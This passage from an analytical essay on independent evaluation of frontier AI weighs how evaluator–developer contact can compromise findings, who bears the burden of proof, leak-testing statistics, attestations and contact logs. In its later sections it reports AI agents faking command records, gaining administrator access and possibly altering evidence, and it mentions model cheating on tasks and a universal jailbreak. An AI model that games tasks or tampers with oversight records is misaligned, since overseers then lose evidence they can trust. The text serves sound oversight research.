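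Another evaluator works alone for an afternoon on a developer's test system, where he enters 200 secret questions. He speaks to nobody, but the system logs every prompt and the developer keeps the log. The log is a useful record of what he did, but it also gives the developer his questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* defines independent evaluation as free of undue influence from the developer and from whoever provides the infrastructure, and in this case the developer also provides the infrastructure.

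Evaluators can avoid this exposure in at least some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, which lets two parties run a test without showing each other their data. The computation took just over a minute. The paper also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

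A third evaluator has collected a model's answers but hasn't marked them yet. Two people from the team that trained the model explain to him over coffee why it words some answers oddly, and he marks the answers the next morning. The explanation may help him recognise correct answers he would otherwise have marked wrong, or it may lead him to accept wrong ones.

| Rule | Unrecorded interview | Logged prompts | Coffee before scoring |
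|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | Finding stands | Score stands | Score stands |
| Conclusive | Finding falls, even if records support it | Score falls, even if nobody opened the log | Score falls, even if a second marker agrees |
| Rebuttable | Suspended until other evidence supports it | Suspended until someone shows that the questions did not affect the model | Suspended until someone shows that the marks are sound |
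| Graded | Suspended only if it rests on the interview alone | Suspended only if the developer could still change the model or its safeguards | Suspended only if the marks depended on his judgment |

With no presumption, all three findings will probably stand, because a critic would need evidence that only the participants have. A conclusive presumption would be too strict. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, so the rule could invalidate most of METR's findings there within weeks.

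The graded rule depends on what the contact could still have affected. If the developer had already frozen the model version and its safeguards, reading the log that evening could not change the answers the model gave that afternoon. But the developer could train its next model on the questions, so the rule would suspend the score from any later test that reused them. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate test so it can rotate them, according to MINT Research.

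Under a graded rule, evaluators do not have to answer for harmless conversations, but someone has to decide which conversations were harmless. The people who had them will be tempted to claim that a conversation about scoring was about something else. A rebuttable presumption that covers all unsupervised contact avoids disputes over which conversations were harmless, but it leads to many more suspended findings.

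### What a presumption would achieve

Without a presumption, readers' ignorance of what was said helps whoever kept no record.

In June, METR (2026) told readers not to treat its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR gave this warning even though it wrote that it had not changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review. METR wasn't proposing a presumption about contact, but such a presumption would rest on similar reasoning, since it would depend on the opportunity for influence and not on proof that anyone had used it.

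Evaluators could also record their contacts quickly. If each of METR's six employees at Anthropic had five work conversations a day and spent a minute noting who took part and what they discussed, the whole team would spend half an hour a day. These notes wouldn't be fully reliable, because the evaluators would write them themselves. But readers could at least learn, for example, that an evaluator had met the training team the day before he marked its model's answers.

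A rule that both sides accept before the test could also change how they behave during it. If an evaluator knows that having coffee with the training team will suspend his score, he has a good reason to mark the answers first, and he can politely cite the rule to put off the meeting. Agreeing on the rule beforehand makes it harder for readers to invent one after they see a result they dislike.

If the rule affected only people who admitted to contact, it could encourage evaluators to hide contact rather than avoid it. An evaluator who reported having coffee with a developer would have his score suspended, while one who kept quiet could publish as normal. The rule would therefore have to treat hidden contact more harshly than contact the evaluator reported promptly. Even then, it would have no effect on a conversation that nobody discovered.

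### Private interviews and company escorts

Some employees will speak candidly only in private, which is probably the best reason not to presume that private conversations compromise a finding. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators can't observe. Drawing on earlier research, they note that people may withhold or alter what they tell reviewers for psychological, organisational and legal reasons.

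Suppose the engineer in the interview knows that her team reviews only half of the serious alerts within a day. She might admit this in private but repeat the official claim if she thinks her managers could hear a recording. The recorded interview would then be easier to verify but less accurate, so a presumption that pushed evaluators towards recorded interviews could leave them with worse information.

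An evaluator can also use a private interview as a lead. If the engineer admits the problem, the evaluator can look for the missing reviews in the alert logs, and the finding will then rest mainly on the logs. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-checking between staff, systems and documents. The graded rule allows this because it suspends only findings that have no support outside the interview.

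A presumption could also encourage supervision that looks like a safeguard but makes the evaluator's findings less reliable. If the rule exempts supervised contact, a developer can supply the supervisor. Reuters reported in October that one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe embedded teams at work to prevent leaks of intellectual property. Such an observer would hear what the evaluator asked and might guess what he planned to test next. Colleagues would also know that someone from the company was listening.

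The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed have made a related complaint about the company's November agreements with evaluators, which limit whom the evaluators can talk to. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the researchers said this structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

However, company supervision doesn't always lead to favourable reports. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August. Both had an escort on site, presumably from OpenAI, and used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still published unfavourable findings, although only in a broad summary. Much of their work probably involved code, which behaves the same whoever is watching, but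 an engineer may describe her own team's failures differently under supervision.

A rule about unsupervised contact would also miss influence that happens through official channels. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood told readers that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

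Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". *Key Institutional Considerations*, which she co-wrote, argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies and is therefore exposed to capture, in which evaluators come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. If this is right, a presumption about individual conversations would address only a small part of the problem.

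### Too few evaluators for frequent reruns

Each suspended finding creates work, and Charnock and colleagues point out that relatively few organisations are qualified to do it. Embedded assessments may already take these organisations' staff away from testing models before release. According to Reuters, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would leave even fewer people available.

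A full rerun can be very expensive. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in computing credits. A second team repeating the whole investigation might have to spend much of that again.

Many doubtful findings can be checked with far less work than a full rerun. A colleague who hasn't met the training team could mark the 200 answers again without repeating the test. A presumption is much easier to defend when it leads to a small check like this. Requiring a full rerun after every unrecorded conversation would take evaluators away from examining new models.

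### Arranging contact to cancel an unwelcome result

A developer could also exploit the presumption. Suppose it learns that an evaluator is about to report a serious weakness in one of its monitors. One of its engineers stops the evaluator in a corridor to talk about the test, and the company then reports the conversation and demands a new evaluation. It would get one if the presumption were conclusive, and would at least gain some time if it were rebuttable.

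Some developers could stop a bad report without arranging unsupervised contact. Charnock and colleagues mention that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out, and OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions in June could have served a similar purpose. Arranging contact becomes more tempting as evaluators gain stronger rights to publish, like those METR now has at Anthropic, because bad reports are then harder to stop.

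An obvious reply is that the presumption should never benefit the party that caused the contact. This works well in the corridor case, where the unfavourable finding against the company would stand. It also works when a developer's system logs secret prompts. Because the developer set up the logging, it couldn't use the log to escape a finding that its model was dangerous, but readers could still doubt a finding that the model was safe.

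The reply is harder to apply to the interview and the coffee. The evaluator may have requested the interview, but the developer approved it and the engineer chose what to say. If an evaluator suggests coffee and two engineers accept, neither side clearly caused the contact more than the other. In an embedded assessment, the developer also invited the evaluator into the building, so it arguably caused everything that followed.

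Knowing who is to blame also doesn't help readers judge whether the finding is accurate. The corridor conversation might have confused the evaluator and led him to misread a log. Although the company would deserve no sympathy, the finding would still be wrong, and other people might act on it.

A better solution is for contact to trigger an extra check but never the removal of a finding. The evaluator would publish on schedule with a note about the contact, and the result of the check would follow. The developer could not use the contact to justify delaying the report or ignoring the weakness in the meantime. Nobody would have to decide who started the conversation, and a company that staged one would usually end up with two unfavourable findings instead of one. The company could still benefit from the note, which might cast enough doubt on the report to reduce its effect during the week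 of a product launch.

### When is a rerun worth its cost?

Whether to presume that contact compromised a result depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *q* be the chance that contact changed the evaluation's conclusion, *R* the loss from an unnecessary rerun, and *M* the loss from relying on a bad result.

If readers presume compromise, they waste *R* whenever the result was sound, so their expected loss is (1 − *q*)*R*. If they let the result stand, they lose *M* whenever it was bad, so their expected loss is *qM*. Presuming compromise is cheaper when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*R*, which means that

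*q* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

With illustrative values of *R* = 1 and *M* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Someone who accepts those values should ask for a rerun even if the result has an 85% chance of being sound. *M* is the harm from a bad result beyond the price of the rerun that would have corrected it, because a necessary rerun also costs money.

Nobody has measured *q* in any of the three cases. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 5% for the interview, 5% for the logged prompts and 20% for the coffee. If the threshold were 10% for all three, readers would suspend only the score that followed the coffee. But the three checks would take different amounts of effort. A second team would have to win the engineer's trust and search the company's records, while an evaluator with equally hard questions in reserve could repeat the secret test quickly.

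| Case (all numbers illustrative) | *q* | *R* | *M* | Threshold | Presume compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded interview | 5% | 3 | 9 | 25% | No |
| Logged prompts, reserve questions available | 5% | 0.2 | 9 | About 2% | Yes |
| Coffee before scoring | 20% | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes |

The rule now treats the interview and the logged prompts differently, even though contact is equally likely to have changed the result in both. A graded rule should therefore depend on how easily someone can check the result, as well as how suspicious the contact looks. If the evaluator had no reserve questions and had to write new ones, *R* might rise to 1, and the score from the logged system would stand.

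*q* also depends on how far the result was from the level that would cause concern. If the model scored 20 points below that level, the coffee almost certainly did not change the conclusion, and *q* might be 1% or less. If it scored two points below, *q* could be well above 20%. An evaluator who has just had an awkward conversation can often tell whether it affected the conclusion by checking this margin.

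The accuracy of these thresholds depends on the estimates behind them. If *M* were 4, the common threshold would rise from 10% to 20%, and if *M* were 19, it would fall to 5%. The formula also assumes that a rerun always gives the right answer. If reruns corrected only half of the bad results, the 10% threshold would double to 20%. This weakens the case for repeating interviews, since an engineer who has already told her story may just repeat it.

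Small risks can also add up over a long assessment. Suppose an evaluator has 100 conversations, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a particular conclusion. The chance that at least one of them changed it is about 9.5%, just under the 10% threshold. After 200 conversations, it is about 18%. A rule that assessed each conversation separately would never suspend the finding, even once the total risk justified a check. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who aren't embedded with the developer should periodically review the findings, which suits gradual influence better than investigating any one conversation.

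By this calculation, a graded rule is better than the other three. Having no presumption makes sense only if *q* is below the threshold after every kind of contact, or if critics can realistically prove their case. A conclusive presumption leaves no room for evidence that would lower *q*, such as a second marker giving the same score. A rebuttable presumption after any contact allows that evidence, but requires evaluators to produce it even when the risk was tiny from the start.

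### Harsh findings and aggrieved employees

False reassurance and false alarms harm different people by different amounts. If the public would lose nine times the cost of a rerun by trusting a dangerous model, but only the cost of a rerun by distrusting a safe one, the thresholds would be 10% for a favourable finding and 50% for an unfavourable one. A developer that had to postpone a release would count the false alarm as a much larger loss. Someone has to decide whose losses count before using these thresholds to treat favourable and unfavourable findings differently.

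Whether a finding favors the developer is also evidence about *q*. A developer's staff usually have more reason to make their company look good than bad, so an evaluator who spends weeks with them and still reports a serious weakness has probably not been too lenient about it. A favorable report after the same contact is harder to interpret, because the company may have earned it or its staff may have swayed the evaluator.

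Aggrieved employees are an exception. Someone in a dispute with her managers might exaggerate a weakness, or tell an evaluator about the alerts her team missed and leave out the ones it caught. The evaluator may find her especially convincing because she seems to be taking a risk by talking. A rule that let every harsh finding stand would not protect against this and would make developers more reluctant to allow private interviews.

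It would be unfair to treat an employee's unhappiness as a sign that she has misled anyone. Thezvi reports that Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". That alone does not show that he steered METR towards a harsh report. OpenAI's statements about the dismissals concern the handling of information and a breach of trust, and in the passages quoted in the press, OpenAI does not accuse the three researchers of misleading METR. One commenter quoted by thezvi said that the three had defended the company when they thought outside criticism was unfair.

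If an employee's known dissatisfaction were enough to suspend a finding, companies could discredit the employees most likely to report a problem. Evaluators should instead apply the same test to praise and complaints. If an engineer says her team ignores alerts and a colleague says it reviews them all, the evaluator should rely on neither claim until the logs support it. The company can open those logs to disprove a false complaint, but nobody outside the company can open them to disprove a false reassurance.

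## Who should have to show that results are unaffected, and what would show it?

The burden of proof includes two duties, producing evidence and persuading, which can fall on different parties. Suppose readers worry that a developer trained its model on an evaluator's secret questions. Only the developer can search its training data for those questions. But the evaluator signed the report, and a regulator may be about to act on it.

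### Who should produce the records?

The simplest rule is that whoever holds a record must produce it. The developer would produce training data, server logs and saved versions of the model. The evaluator would produce its test plan, the model's raw answers, the scores and any notes on its contacts with the developer's staff.

Evaluators already have guidance on much of what they should have to show. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that they disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, to repeat it. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and of any second model that graded them, and to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. These records are meant to help others repeat the test, but they can also settle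 disputes about contact. For example, if an evaluator met the training team, the timestamps on his grades show whether he gave them before or after the meeting.

Developers and evaluators can produce a record without publishing it. A developer could show its training data to one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and an evaluator could do the same with its secret questions.

The rule also has to cover missing records. If losing a log hurts only the other side, the party holding it has a reason to lose it. Readers should therefore resolve doubts about a missing log against the party that should have kept it, unless that party has a convincing explanation.

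### Who should have to persuade?

| Party | Evidence it holds | What it gains from the result | Problem with giving it the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Plans, answers, marks, notes | Reputation, perhaps future access | Can't show what happened inside the company |
| Developer | Training data, logs, model versions | A favourable finding helps it release the model | Has no wish to defend an unfavourable finding |
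| Whoever relies on the result | Often none | Support for a decision or an argument | Needs the other parties' records |
| Neutral reviewer | Only what others hand over | Nothing | Can't both make the case and judge it |

If the evaluator always had to prove that its results were unaffected, a developer could keep an unwelcome finding from being accepted by withholding its records. Evaluators also differ in how much they gain from pleasing a developer. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An evaluator that couldn't survive without access would need to give more evidence that its results were unaffected.

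The developer knows the most and usually has the most at stake. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warns that organisations may evaluate themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. The same probably applies to a developer defending a flattering result. But giving the developer the burden of proof works only for flattering results. If METR reports that a monitor at Anthropic is weak, Anthropic would lose nothing by failing to prove that the finding was free of influence.

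A neutral reviewer is better suited to deciding whether the others have made their case. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit body that would oversee auditors using government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. If policymakers created such a body, it could inspect confidential records and hear both sides.

The burden of proof fits best with whoever relies on the result. A developer that cites a low score on a biological weapons test to justify a release would have to show that contact didn't produce the score. A critic who cites a finding that a monitor is weak would likewise have to defend it. If the company refuses to open its alert logs, the doubt counts against it. As in anti-doping cases, neither side should have to answer until someone identifies a specific contact that could plausibly have changed the result.

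A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much it matters who has the burden of proof, although it didn't involve private contact. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem and said its own testing confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but UK AISI couldn't properly test that version. OpenAI's claim would stand if critics had to prove that the safeguards still failed, but if OpenAI had to prove that they worked, the claim would remain unproven until an outsider had tested the released version.

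### Which evidence fits which problem?

An evaluator can test for leakage by comparing the model's scores on the exposed questions with its scores on fresh held-out ones, as with FrontierMath. To check that the two sets are equally hard, the evaluator can give both to a model completed before the leak.

Equal scores on old and new questions don't rule out a vaguer leak, such as a hint that a biology test is mostly about failed cell cultures. If the developer trains the model heavily on that subject, the model will do equally well on both sets of questions about it, and both scores will overstate its ability in the rest of biology.

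To check for biased scoring, a second team can mark the same answers without knowing which model wrote them or what marks the first team gave. This needs far fewer answers than a leak test because both teams judge identical material. Suppose the teams disagree on ten of 200 answers, and the first team is more generous on nine of those. If the teams were equally generous overall, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The first team's marks would also put the model's score four percentage points higher than the second team's.

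Blind rescoring also has limits. Markers may recognise a model from its style. If a conversation with the developer led the first team to loosen the scoring rules, a second team using those rules will repeat the error. Rescoring also can't show how the model would have answered questions that somebody dropped.

**Changes to the plan.** NAAIMES describes preregistering an evaluation as best practice. UK AISI does this by settling its plan and drafting its report in advance. If the final report omits a planned test, readers can ask why. The evaluator may have a good reason, such as a flaw in the test, so the omission doesn't prove that the developer influenced the evaluation. But the evaluator needs a stronger explanation if it dropped the test the day after meeting the team responsible for the safeguard being tested.

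A plan can't reveal influence that came before it. An evaluator who spent four months at a company last year may write this year's plan around its engineers' view of which risks matter. A continuous assessment also has no single point before contact at which to set a plan, so the evaluator would have to commit to a new one for each piece of work. NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules as they go to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If they also recorded recent conversations with the developer, a reviewer could compare those conversations with the changes.

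**Altered files.** A file hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character in a log changes its hash, and with a modern method nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. If a developer gives a third party the hashes of its model and logs on Monday, anyone who receives the files on Friday can recalculate the hashes and see whether the files have changed. An evaluator can likewise share hashes of its questions without revealing the questions.

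A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as it was on Monday. The log may already have been incomplete, and the developer's servers may have run a different model from the one in the file. Checking what the servers ran requires access to them, or a way for the computer to certify which model it loaded.

These checks work less well when embedded evaluators have formed a judgment from months of documents and conversations. A second team could read the same evidence without meeting the developer's staff and write its own conclusion. If the two teams agreed, the first team's friendships with the staff would be a less likely explanation for its conclusion. But the second team would see only the evidence the first had collected, so neither report would cover what the first team hadn't asked about.

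### What a developer's attestation adds

Some facts are almost impossible for outsiders to check, such as whether anyone put the test questions into the training data of an unreleased model. An evaluator can ask the developer to sign a statement about such facts.

METR tried something similar when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, by giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that the measured abilities and monitoring results weren't misleading. Readers can't easily share that confidence, because METR redacted the checklist's specific wording from the public report. Lucas Sato, explaining the redactions for METR, said they didn't affect its conclusions.

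Later that year METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report. METR also asked Anthropic for assurances about the models, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. One follow-up helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

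A company can therefore give a false assurance without meaning to, because one team doesn't know what another has done. Asking several people the same question may reveal this kind of mistake, but it is less useful against a company that intends to deceive. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

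A signed denial is weaker evidence the more readily a guilty company would sign it. Suppose one company in ten has trained on leaked questions, and 95% of innocent companies would sign a denial, as would half of the guilty ones. A signature then lowers the chance that a company trained on them from 10% to about 5.5%, while a refusal raises it to about 53%. If 90% of guilty companies would sign, a signature lowers the chance only to 9.5%.

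With these invented numbers, readers learn much more from a refusal than from a signature, which makes Apollo's right to report OpenAI's refusals valuable. OpenAI says it has a process for giving evaluators statements about things they have learned informally, according to Boise State Public Radio. A refusal will stand out if the company signs such statements routinely, but readers will learn little from one if the company often refuses for legal reasons unrelated to the facts.

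A specific statement is also more useful than a general one. A company that states only "We did not misuse the evaluation" can decide for itself what counts as misuse. A better statement would identify the test files by their hashes, list the training datasets that staff searched and the dates they covered, and be signed by the person responsible for the search. A reviewer could then repeat part of the search.

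Evaluators still have to rely partly on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which depend partly on how far an audit relies on information from the company, and considers the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. No current evaluation could meet a rule that required proof that the developer hadn't lied. A more realistic rule would require a direct test wherever one exists and a specific signed statement for everything else.

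### When the numbers don't settle it

Suppose a model answers 156 of 200 exposed questions correctly, or 78%, and 140 of 200 fresh ones, or 70%. The two sets are equally hard, so the gap of eight percentage points could be due to leakage or chance. Its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −0.6 to 16.6 points.

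This interval includes both zero and 16 points, so the evaluator has shown neither that the leak inflated the score nor that the score is unaffected. The developer can therefore rely on the 78% if critics have to show that the leak inflated it, but not if the developer has to show that it didn't.

With 1,000 questions in each set and the same two scores, the interval narrows to between about 4.2 and 11.8 points. The exposed score is then clearly inflated, no matter who has the burden of proof. With only 200 questions in each set, an evaluator would miss a real inflation of eight points more than half the time.

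The conclusion also depends on the choice of test. A critic who asks only whether the exposed score is too high can use a one-sided test. If there were no real difference, a gap of at least eight points in that direction would occur about 3.4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit, so the same data would count as proof of inflation. If critics had to show only that inflation was more likely than not, they would probably succeed with these scores. The parties should agree on the test and the standard of proof before seeing the scores, so that nobody can pick the ones that give the result they want.

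### The cost of proving no effect

A developer that has to show contact made no difference faces a much larger task. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the parties first have to agree on the largest difference they will accept, such as three points.

The evaluator can then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the exposed score is three or more points too high and the other to rule out that it is three or more points too low. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

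Assume that the model's true score is 70% on both sets, so the leak really did no harm. For the evaluator to have an 80% chance of passing both tests, three points must equal about 2.93 standard errors. Of these, 1.645 come from the 5% tests and 1.282 allow for the observed gap varying by chance. The number of questions needed in each set is

*n* = 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,000.

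That makes 8,000 questions altogether. If the parties worry only about inflation, one of the two tests is enough, and each set needs only about 2,900 questions.

A developer might manage this with short multiple-choice questions, but many important tests consist of a few hundred long tasks, such as repairing a large piece of software. If each task takes two working days to write and check, 4,000 new ones would take about 32 person-years. An evaluator with 300 tasks, half exposed and half fresh, could expect to show only that the difference was below about 15 or 16 points. A leak with a smaller effect than that could still change the conclusion.

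Writing more fresh tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. If the exposed set has only 200 tasks, chance variation in that set keeps the margin at about 9.5 points, however many fresh tasks the evaluator adds. Running each task several times, as NAAIMES recommends, reduces the variation in how the model performs on a given task but doesn't remove the variation from the choice of tasks.

Evaluators need fewer tasks if they rewrite each exposed task with different details and compare the model's results on each pair. If the correlation between the paired results is 0.8, about 800 pairs give the same precision as two unrelated sets of 4,000 tasks each. But a close copy is less likely to reveal a leak, since a model that has learned to solve the original may also be able to solve the copy.

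Replacing the doubtful score is usually easier than defending it. The fresh score of 70% doesn't depend on whether the old questions leaked, and its 95% interval runs from about 63.6% to 76.4%. If the level of concern is 85%, the evaluator needs no more fresh questions. If the result has to be accurate to within three points, about 900 fresh questions are enough, compared with 8,000 to show that the exposed score was sound.

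A small leak may also matter less than other doubts about a test of long tasks. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon suite of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. Proving that a conversation had moved such a score by less than three points would be of little use while readers still disagreed about how to count the cheating.

### What should happen when proof fails?

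The remedy should depend on how much of the result is in doubt and how easily someone can repeat that part.

Rerunning the doubtful part of an evaluation is the best remedy when the evaluator can remove the cause of the doubt. The evaluator would use new questions after a leak, or new markers after a conversation about scoring. NAAIMES advises evaluators who find a problem to consider whether they need to rerun the affected portions, and to record what they did about it.

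If only some questions are in doubt, the evaluator can discard them. Suppose a server log shows that the developer saw 40 of the 200 questions in the example. The model got 38 of those right, and 118 of the other 160. Without the 40, its score falls from 78% to about 74%. The evaluator must remove every question that the developer saw, including the ones the model got wrong, because removing only suspicious successes would bias the score downwards. He should also check which topics the remaining questions cover. If the 40 included all the questions about one dangerous technique, the new score doesn't measure the model's ability with that technique.

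Publishing with a qualification makes sense when the evidence is still useful but nobody can repeat it, as with many interviews. The qualification should identify the conclusion in doubt and say how the contact could have changed it. For example, "The finding that staff review alerts promptly rests on one private interview, and we did not see the logs" tells readers what to discount, while a general statement that the evaluator had informal contact with staff does not.

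Readers can miss such notes when a developer quotes only the headline result. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion.

An evaluator may have to revise a finding after publication if the evidence behind it changes. METR (2026) wrote two reviews of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic sent it a revised version in March that was not yet public. METR promised to publish an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. An evaluator could likewise promise to reissue a report if an undisclosed conversation or leak came to light.

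*Frontier AI Auditing* would make some revisions automatic, much as *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes for model updates. A finding would lapse when one of its key stated assumptions no longer held. For example, if auditors had assumed that the developer never saw the questions, evidence that it had would suspend the score. This rule depends on somebody reporting the leak. Charnock and colleagues point out a similar weakness in assessments triggered by events, because many such events are visible only inside the company.

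Evaluators should rarely withdraw a report, because doing so also removes its sound findings. Withdrawal is appropriate when the main conclusion depends on doubtful evidence that the evaluator can't repeat, separate or adequately qualify. For example, an evaluator might have to withdraw a report that called a model safe if the developer had substituted a weaker model throughout the test and then deleted the original. The developer would then have no valid result to support its claim that the model was safe. The evaluator should leave a public notice explaining the withdrawal, so that nobody assumes the test never took place.

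## Which controls protect results, and how does each fail?

Preventing harmful contact is usually easier than proving afterwards that the contact that occurred did no harm. Evaluators and developers already have many controls, but several, such as company laptops, escorts and review of notes by lawyers, mainly protect the developer's trade secrets.

Some of these controls come from other fields. In American patent lawsuits, experts may have to read a company's source code on its secured computers, without taking copies away. This protects the company but doesn't make the expert's opinion more accurate. European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems, which protects the result because they can't accidentally change the records they are checking.

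A control that protects secrets can also make a result less reliable. If an evaluator writes his plans on the developer's laptop, the developer may be able to read them. A developer's lawyer who screens his notes every evening learns what the report will probably say weeks before he finishes it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag evaluators' traffic, so that a simulated attack doesn't set off a real alarm. But if the employees who review alerts can see the tag, they know which alerts are tests, and the evaluator won't learn how they treat alerts they think are real. The developer could avoid this by hiding the tag until the employees have recorded a decision.

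### Who should watch?

Under the proposal Reuters reported in October, company employees would watch embedded teams to prevent leaks of trade secrets. These observers could also give some protection to the results of technical work on live systems, by noticing when an evaluator changes a software setting and forgets to restore it.

An observer may affect an interview more than a physical measurement. International nuclear inspectors may have to let a government's representatives accompany them, but the representatives' presence doesn't change the weight of a container of uranium. In an interview, an engineer may leave out her doubts about a monitor because she can't be sure the observer won't report them, even if the observer never does. Observers probably lead to more official answers and fewer admissions, although nobody has measured this effect in an AI company.

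Developers that insist on observers could have them present only during work that could damage a live system or expose unusually sensitive files. The observers should not report to the managers of the team under examination, and they should leave before interviews start.

A colleague from the evaluator's own organisation is better suited to interviews. The two can compare notes the same day, and one may notice that the other has stopped asking awkward questions. However, each interview takes twice as much of the evaluators' time. The arrangement fails when both become friendly with the same engineers, or when both want the company to invite their organisation back.

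Pairing evaluators from different organisations gives some protection. METR's *Updates* page notes that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system together. Because they had different employers, neither could protect a colleague's reputation simply by keeping quiet. However, both organisations still depended on OpenAI for access.

A neutral observer who works for neither side could watch a few events that are especially hard to reconstruct, such as the moment when an evaluator first sends held-out questions to a developer's servers. Watching everything would be impractical, and watching a random sample would miss a lot. If five of an assessment's 200 meetings involve improper pressure, an observer who attends a random 10% of the meetings has about a 41% chance of attending at least one of the five. People may also behave better when the observer is there.

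Neutral observers would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a problem, permission to hear trade secrets, and pay from someone other than the developer. AI evaluation has no established profession of such observers, so for now evaluators can more realistically work in pairs and use neutral observers only for the most important steps.

### What to record

A contact log can summarize conversations without transcribing each one. An entry might read: "3 March, 14:00 to 14:40. Evaluators A and B spoke to employee 17 about how her team reviews alerts. They opened two files, ran one database query and changed no settings." The entry should also include the file names and the exact query so that a reviewer can repeat the search.

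Log entries about changes need more detail than other entries. If an evaluator changes a setting, the log should include the old value, the new value, the reason for the change and the time the evaluator restored the original. This would help others distinguish a weakness in the developer's system from a gap the evaluator created.

Who holds the log also matters. METR's team at Anthropic uses company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, so Anthropic is well placed to record what the team does on it. A log that only the company holds can protect its secrets, but critics would have little reason to trust that log in a dispute about the company's own conduct.

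An evaluator's copy is also vulnerable to attack, because keeping detailed notes on several developers makes the evaluator an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

As a sensible compromise, the developer and the evaluator can each keep the parts of the log they create, while a third party holds only the file hashes. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it. If someone edits Tuesday's entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in Wednesday's. They could recalculate every later hash, but the last one would then differ from the one the third party received on Friday.

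Hashes reveal edits but not omissions. The Hugging Face investigation suggests a way to look for omissions. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a separate check. The investigators randomly picked 100 messages that AI agents had posted on a shared board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

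A reviewer could check a contact log in the same way, by drawing 100 meetings from the company's calendar and looking for each in the log. If all 100 are there, the log probably includes at least 97% of the meetings in the calendar. This check would miss a conversation in a corridor, which appears in neither record.

AI agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR and Redwood Research estimated that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained fake records of commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the successful fakes they found were small experiments. But agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the message board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

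Evaluators can't use a log to settle a dispute about human contact if an AI agent could have rewritten it, so they should promptly copy important logs to a place where the models under test can't change them. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### Protecting the people in the log

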